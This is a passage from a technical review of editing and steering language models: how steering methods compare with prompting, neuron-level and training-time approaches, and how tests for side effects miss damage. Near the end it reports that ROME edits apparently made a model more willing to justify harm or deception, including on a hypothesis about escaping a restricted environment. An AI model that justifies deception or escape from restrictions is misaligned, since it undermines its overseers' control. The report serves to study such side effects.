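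| Method | What it changes | Average overall score (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text before the instruction | 0.894 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | All the weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Small trained additions to the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction, trained for both detecting and steering | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | One direction, computed from examples | 0.239 |
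| Autoencoder feature | One direction, found without labelled examples | 0.165 |

The most fine-grained targets performed worst. Stronger steering lowered the instruction score for every method. In earlier layers, strong enough steering also lowered the concept score, so the model stopped doing even what the experimenter wanted. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research with similar results, including a study that steered features to reduce social bias. They also cite an exception, where autoencoders offered the best available trade-off for stopping a model from using regular expressions in code.

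The autoencoders' poor result came partly from their feature labels. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from a language model's descriptions of the features, and they acknowledge that these descriptions are often about particular words and miss broader ideas. A feature with the wrong label will fail the test even if it steers something else well.

Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features differently, by matching the features of the nine-billion-weight Gemma 2 to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They discarded features with little effect on the output, kept the 50 best matches for each site and chose a dose for each feature separately, between 100 and 575. For several sites, the overall score was then about the same as AxBench's LoRA result, which was roughly 0.6 for this model, though prompting still did better.

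This shows that some features steer well, but not that an editor can find one for a given purpose, because Jørgensen and Hansen started with the features and looked for names that suited them. Someone who wants to change a particular behaviour has to start with the behaviour. Prompting scores also rose, perhaps because the tags were simpler concepts than AxBench's. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for production.

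Both studies rate only the steered response, so they would miss damage to arithmetic or to unrelated facts. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) also measures side effects on language quality, task abilities, safety and reliability, and finds a similar result. In the two models it tests, any activation steering method that had a stronger effect on the target than prompting also caused more side effects overall. Stronger steering generally increased both the effect on the target and the side effects. Methods that train their intervention tended to have a better trade-off than those that compute it directly, which agrees with the gap between ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means.

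Prompting can't replace every internal edit, because it can't remove hazardous knowledge from a model that other people can download. Tests of style or subject matter also favor prompting, since developers train these models to follow instructions. But for changing how a model writes, intervening inside the network has so far been no more precise than prompting.

### A safe dose on one test may be unsafe on another

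Stronger steering usually increases both the target effect and the damage, so a single score for a steering method depends on the strength used. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore measures a frontier, which gives the strongest effect on each behaviour for each permitted loss on a set of protected benchmarks. The paper uses contrastive activation addition, which computes the steering direction from pairs of contrasting examples. To be cautious, it takes each loss to be the largest value in its confidence interval, so a 1-point fall in accuracy, give or take 2, counts as a fall of 3.

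The experimenters then fixed the dose and tested it on new data. The computed directions changed behaviour much more than control directions did, including controls of the same length and controls made from examples with shuffled labels. So the effect depends on the direction itself, not just on disturbing the model. However, the fixed settings could still harm abilities outside the protected set, and the change in behaviour didn't always carry over to open-ended writing.

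Choosing steering directions that overlap as little as possible with those of other behaviours would probably do only a limited amount to prevent unexpected side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tested this by steering 67 behaviours in three models and measuring the effect of each on all the others. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the effect that steering one behaviour had on the other.

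That is surprisingly little, given that in the tests of CLaRE, the overlap between two facts' representations correlated strongly with the damage from weight edits. The studies differ in many ways, including how the researchers chose their pairs. Another reason may be that overlap describes only the moment of intervention. Later layers respond to the altered stream, and two perpendicular directions can still feed into the same later component. Even so, in the same study, a method that doesn't rely on similarity alone could rank the side effects in advance and predict whether steering would strengthen or weaken each behaviour.

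### The case for individual neurons

An MLP neuron works somewhat like a feature with a built-in detector. When it is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. Editing neurons doesn't require an autoencoder, so there is no reconstruction error. But most researchers avoided neurons because each one seemed to respond to several unrelated things.

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this was largely a misreading. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative) have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. Cammarata suggests that most neurons with apparently unrelated jobs started with one and developed the others from it. For example, a neuron that detected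 the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata concedes that the percentages depend on the thresholds chosen, including how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

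A neuron with a single function can still be a poor target for an edit. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the token "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the man who wrote the fourth Gospel. By their measure this neuron is clean, since it contributes the same thing each time. But zeroing it to remove the fact about the program would also remove support for the fact about the Gospel. Cammarata's figure has a similar limitation because it counts a neuron's two poles separately, while deleting the neuron removes both, and they may have different functions.

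Shone and Dunlap found that a model usually keeps getting a fact right until an experimenter changes many neurons, so an edit to only a few might not work. Most of these neurons represent ideas related to the fact, which lets a person understand how the model recalls it. But a mechanism that people can understand isn't necessarily separable from others, and other facts may depend on each neuron added to the edit.

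How many neurons a model uses at once is also in dispute. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) zeroed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert subnetworks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in each run. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. In a reply on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on the increase in loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These counts include all the neurons needed to predict a token, so a single fact may need far fewer.

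None of these results measures the side effects of a targeted edit. Zeroing the weakest activations shows that the model can do without them on average, and counting a neuron's functions shows what it does. To test whether neurons are better targets, researchers would have to edit them until a chosen fact changed, then compare the harm to related and unrelated abilities with the harm from ROME or a clamped feature at the same success rate.

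The closest result is in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), where Shone and Dunlap steered models using neurons' output vectors. This worked about as well as trained methods, without any training or labelled examples. That makes neurons easier to use, but it doesn't show that editing them causes less damage.

Earlier experiments give mixed evidence on whether editing neurons is more precise. Li and Subramani separated tasks better with neurons than with larger components. But Qin and colleagues destroyed a small Llama model by removing four neurons together, each of which would have looked safe to edit on its own.

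### Training a model so that parts come out cleanly

All these methods look for separate parts in a model that nobody trained to have them. The alternative is to impose the separation during training. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this by controlling which weights learn from which data. An ordinary training step moves every weight against the gradient of the loss $\mathcal L$. With routing, the step becomes

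$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\; M(x) \odot \nabla_W \mathcal L(x)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $M(x)$ is a mask that depends on the training text $x$. For text about virology, the mask might be 1 for a reserved block of neurons and 0 elsewhere, so that only the reserved block learns from it. After training, the developer deletes the block.

Cloud and colleagues found that they could remove abilities this way even when they applied routing to only a limited part of the relevant data. This matters because nobody can label every sentence about viruses in a training set. Partial routing plausibly works because, once the reserved block handles a topic well, the rest of the network has less to learn from unlabelled text on that topic.

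Unlike editing, the method requires developers to choose the topic before training, and they can't apply it to an existing model without training it further. Topics also overlap. Text about viruses teaches ordinary cell biology too, so if only the reserved block learns from that text, deleting the block may remove some knowledge of cell biology.

Training a weight-sparse transformer separates its parts without anyone naming a topic in advance. The training forces most weights to be exactly zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others, and a task can run on a small circuit. Gao and colleagues trained such models at OpenAI in 2025 and found that sparser weights gave simpler circuits but less capable models. Larger models improved the trade-off, but the circuits were hard to keep understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than GPT-J's six billion weights.

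A small circuit is easier to delete, but other tasks may also depend on it. Removing everything else shows only whether the circuit can do its task alone. Testing whether it can be removed without harming other tasks would mean deleting it and measuring every other task, as Li and Subramani did in ordinary models.

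## How side effects are measured, and what the usual tests miss

To check an edit for side effects, researchers usually ask the edited model a few questions whose answers should have stayed the same. This locality test takes little compute, but a model can pass it even when it can no longer write coherent text. Longer, more open-ended tests have found damage that the locality test misses.

### How researchers score locality

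CounterFact includes ten neighbourhood prompts for each edit, all about other subjects that share the old answer. The model passes a prompt if it gives the old answer a higher probability than the new one. The other common dataset, zsRE, includes one unrelated question and a reference answer for each edit, and the score is the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly.

When researchers score an answer with several tokens, they often use teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens $y$ in place of the model's own predictions $\hat y$:

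$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{teacher forcing:}\quad & \hat y_j = \arg\max_v P(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})\\
\text{free generation:}\quad & \hat y_j = \arg\max_v P(v \mid x, \hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_{j-1})
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose the question $x$ is where someone works, and the answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". A model that begins with "Illinois" gets the first word wrong. The scorer then supplies "Massachusetts", after which almost any model will predict "Institute of Technology". If each word is one token, the model scores 75% without knowing where the person works.

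Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, measured this effect by testing an unedited Llama 3 8B on 2,000 of zsRE's locality questions. The model's own answers agreed with the reference answers on only 33% of them. Its teacher-forced score was 40.6% where the answers agreed and 37.6% on the rest, so the score hardly depended on whether the model knew the fact. Requiring every token to match was far too strict, because the model then scored 0.5% even on the questions where its own answer agreed with the reference.

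Comparing two answers, as CounterFact does, has the opposite fault. Suppose an edit to the Eiffel Tower lowers the probability of "Paris" as the Louvre's location from 80% to 5%, and raises that of "Rome" from 1% to 2%. The model passes, although it now gives 93% of the probability to other words. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the edited model with the original instead of with a reference answer. Their simplest measure is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token:

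$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_w P_{\text{original}}(w)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{original}}(w)}{P_{\text{edited}}(w)}$$

This is zero if nothing has changed and at least 1.9 in the Louvre example.

CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts also leave out the edited subject, which is where an edit has its strongest effect. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, moved the Louvre to Rome in GPT-2 Medium. When a text mentioned the Louvre, the model then completed even "Obama was born in" with "Rome". To test for this, they put a statement of the edit before every neighbourhood prompt. The scores for GPT-J were:

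| Editor | Usual prompts | Edit stated first |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 83% | 63% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

The unedited model also lost 20 points, perhaps because language models tend to repeat recent words. ROME lost 46 points and MEMIT 42, so most of their decline needs another explanation. A likely one is that naming the subject makes the edited layer output an unusually strong vector, which later attention heads can copy into the answer to a different question. Constrained fine-tuning lost only 25 points and moved from joint last among the editing methods to first.

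### An edit that passes while the model collapses

Yang and colleagues compared two ROME edits to GPT-2 XL in their study of disabling edits. One changed the maker of Motion, an Apple product, to Microsoft, and the other changed the location of Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto.

| | Unedited | Motion edit | Vanderbilt edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality (1 is perfect) | – | 1 | 0 |
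| Consistency with reference texts | – | 69.1 | 43.7 |
| Fluency | – | 612 | 643 |
| Perplexity | 68.4 | 6,275 | 68.4 |
| Physical common sense (chance: 50%) | 70.8% | 54.6% | 70.8% |

The Motion edit raised the model's perplexity 92-fold and reduced its common-sense score almost to chance, yet its locality score was perfect. The Vanderbilt edit failed on locality but did no measurable general harm. Locality questions need only short answers, and a handful of them cover very little of what a model can do.

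The two scores for generated text were no better at revealing the collapse. Consistency measures how closely the words in the model's text match those in reference texts, and the collapsed model scored higher on it. Fluency measures the variety of two- and three-word sequences, so it falls when a model repeats itself, but varied nonsense can score well.

### Perplexity as a cheap test for collapse

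Running a full set of benchmarks after every edit would take too long, so Yang and colleagues proposed measuring perplexity on a fixed set of ordinary sentences. They collected 10,000 sentences from books, Wikipedia and web pages, and found that samples of 50 or 1,000 worked about as well as all 10,000.

One study checked whether perplexity tracks ability by using various editors to produce 23 versions each of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, with perplexities ranging from normal to about 50,000. Higher perplexity generally went with worse performance, and the rank correlation was statistically significant for every task tested (p < 0.01). It was weaker for two question-answering tasks because the models already failed those at lower perplexities, so their scores couldn't fall much further as perplexity rose.

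This is good evidence that perplexity detects severe damage, but weaker evidence that it detects mild damage, because the researchers spaced most of the versions evenly between the original perplexity and 1,000, roughly 50 apart. Llama 2 starts at 37, so even the first step would more than double its perplexity.

Another of their experiments shows what a threshold of 1,000 can miss. They made 107 ordinary CounterFact edits to Llama 2 7B, one after another:

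| Editor | Perplexity | Physical common sense | Predicting a passage's last word | Answering factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 37 | 78.5% | 68.1% | 18.6% |
| ROME | 38 | 78.0% | 67.3% | 17.3% |
| MEMIT | 100 | 70.7% | 49.2% | 1.2% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 2,170 | 57.6% | 0% | 0% |
| MEND | 44,600 | 51.6% | 0% | 0% |

After the MEMIT edits, perplexity was only a tenth of the threshold, but the model had lost nearly all its ability to answer factual questions. A rise in perplexity relative to the unedited model is therefore a better warning than a fixed threshold. ROME had a good result here, but Li, Liu and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B had collapsed after 100 ROME edits, so one series of edits can't establish that a method is safe.

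### Standard scores and realistic ones

Teacher forcing also inflates estimates of how often edits succeed. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editors on three models with seven or eight billion weights, making one edit at a time. They used zsRE, CounterFact and QAEdit, a new set of 19,249 questions from ordinary question-answering tests. Average success fell from 95.6% under standard scoring to 43.8% under realistic scoring on zsRE, from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, and from 95.6% to 38.9% on QAEdit.

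To find the cause, they varied one part of the scoring at a time, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 QAEdit questions. Their results are arranged here as a series of steps, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. WISE and GRACE are editors that store new facts in a separate memory, and ROME refers here to the repaired version.

| Scoring | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
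| Standard | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Add a short instruction before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| Replace teacher forcing with free generation | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| Have a language model judge the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| Let the answer run to a natural stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0% |

ROME's score drops most at the last step. Standard scoring cuts the model's answer off at the length of the reference answer, so it ignores anything the model writes afterwards. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the physics Nobel Prize, then kept repeating the name. Another answered "April 1st" and then contradicted itself. For GRACE, adding one line of instructions made most edits fail.

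The judge had instructions to mark repeated answers as wrong, so some of these failures occurred because the model didn't stop after answering, even though it had learned the fact. An unedited model may also keep going. Scoring it the same way on questions it already answers correctly would show how much of the problem comes from editing.

Realistic scoring changed the locality results less after a single edit. In Llama 3 8B, ROME's locality on QAEdit fell from 98.2% to 92.0%, though fine-tuning's fell from 91.7% to 61.0%. After 1,000 successive edits, WISE's locality was 74.3% by the standard score and 10.4% by the realistic one. GRACE scored 100% on both, but only 2.2% of its edits worked under realistic scoring. An editor that changes almost nothing will have high locality, so the score means little without the success rate.

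Researchers have only partly changed their methods since then. *KLOD* (2026) still uses teacher forcing, the standard protocol, for its main results and adds a check with free generation on 500 cases. *HoReN* (2026) generates freely but fixes the output length to that of the reference answer, so it would miss the largest loss in ROME's column. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats free generation as a core measure.

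Further problems appear in longer texts. In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) asked edited models to write one passage about the edited subject and another about something closely related. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, the second passage might be about the Champ de Mars, the park where the tower stands. Scores for these passages had little or no correlation with scores for short answers. ROME and MEMIT, which often did best on short answers, changed more of the surrounding facts than other editing methods. Volunteers also rated ROME's passages below those of the unedited model on most measures, although they judged only 12 pairs of prompts.

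### Searching for unexpected changes

All these tests look for damage that somebody thought to measure. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, instead compare what the original and altered models write:

1. Group a large set of prompts by topic, and have both models respond to the same prompts.
2. For each group, show a language model 20 responses from each model and have it describe a difference in words. This description is the hypothesis.
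3. Give a second language model the hypothesis and one response to a prompt not used in step 2. Without knowing which model wrote the response, it rates from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the description of the original model.
4. Repeat step 3 for many responses, and test whether the original model's responses get higher ratings than the altered model's.

With hundreds of hypotheses, some will pass such a test by luck. The researchers control this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. They sort the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest $i$ for which

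$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{M} \times 0.05$$

and accept the first $i$ hypotheses. With four p-values of 0.001, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.2, the limits are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so the first three pass. The procedure aims to keep the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted hypotheses to 5% or less.

Pope and colleagues first tried the method on known differences, by instructing a model to adopt one of 36 personas, such as a believer in Hinduism. At least one accepted hypothesis identified the persona in every run, even without prompts on that persona's own topic. They then tested three real interventions. One was a series of ten ROME edits to Llama 3 8B. Another was reasoning distillation, which trained a Llama 3.1 8B model on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The third was fine-tuning meant to make Llama 2 7B forget Harry Potter. The table gives the average number of accepted hypotheses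 over three runs:

| Prompts | ROME edits | Reasoning distillation | Harry Potter unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions and personality (135 hypotheses) | 41 | 108 | 0 |
| Openings of Wikipedia sentences (50) | 37 | 25 | 10 |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions (15) | 13 | 13 | 1 |

The ROME edits looked successful by the usual measures. Accuracy on the edited facts rose from 36% to 98%, and locality was 80%. Results on a yes-or-no test of the model's opinions changed by only about 1.5 percentage points on average. But in free text, the edited model often wrote about the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, whatever the prompt. It recast entertainers as exiles, political prisoners or assassination victims, and invented human-rights awards for them. It also turned ordinary prompts into questionnaires with rating scales.

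Two of the ten edits had Tirana (the capital of Albania) and Tajikistan as their new answers, so the political themes probably came from those edits. Pope and colleagues suggest that the questionnaires came from the edits' question format. Ten edits about other places would test the first explanation, and writing the same edits as statements would test the second.

They also report, on weaker evidence, that the edited model was more willing to justify harm or deception. For a hypothesis about escaping from a restricted environment, a response from the original model got the higher rating only 58% of the time, compared with 88% for the invented biographies and 50% for guessing. The number of accepted hypotheses also depends on the rating model. Two alternative raters accepted about half as many for the ROME edits.

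Distillation made the model reason step by step, stay on topic and reject harmful suggestions more consistently. The unlearned model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or assigned people the wrong roles, even on prompts unrelated to Harry Potter. These changes were mild, and the opinion prompts didn't reveal them, so a search like this can find only differences that its prompts bring out. An accepted hypothesis also often combines several differences, and passing the test doesn't show that all of them are real.

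### What a sound test would include

Each of the following tests would catch a failure that a standard locality score or a single ablation can miss:

| Test | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|
| Perplexity after every edit | The rare edit that ruins a model but barely moves an average |
| Free generation, with short answers and long passages | Correct answers followed by repetition or contradiction, and invented biographies |
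| Broad abilities, including tasks with written answers | MEMIT's loss of factual question answering at a perplexity of only 100 |
| Related facts, including prompts that name the edited subject | A tower in Rome that is still in France, or "Rome" as Obama's birthplace |
| Several ablation values | Damage caused by the replacement value, or a vital constant output that mean ablation leaves in place |
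| Joint ablation of likely backups | A component that looks unimportant because others make up for its loss |

When testing an edit, researchers should also run every test on the unedited model, with the same prompts and scoring. Otherwise, they can't separate the effect of the edit from tendencies the model already had, such as repeating recent words. In a long series of edits, they should also retest the early ones at the end. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 100 facts into Llama 3 8B in batches of 20, the first batch worked well initially but deteriorated sharply as later batches were added.

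The related facts should include some that are close to the edited fact in the model's internal representations, not just in meaning. A measure of representational overlap such as CLaRE can identify these before the edit.

Comparing zero ablation with mean ablation is useful because only zero ablation removes a component's constant output. If their results differ, resampling the output or replacing it with an optimal constant can help show whether the replacement value was harmful or the model lost something it needs on every prompt.

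Testing every combination of components is impractical because even GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Conditional co-ablation can narrow the search by ranking the heads that matter more once the main heads are ablated. Researchers can then ablate the main heads together with the top candidates, and compare the damage with that from ablating the main heads together with the same number of random heads from the candidates' layers.
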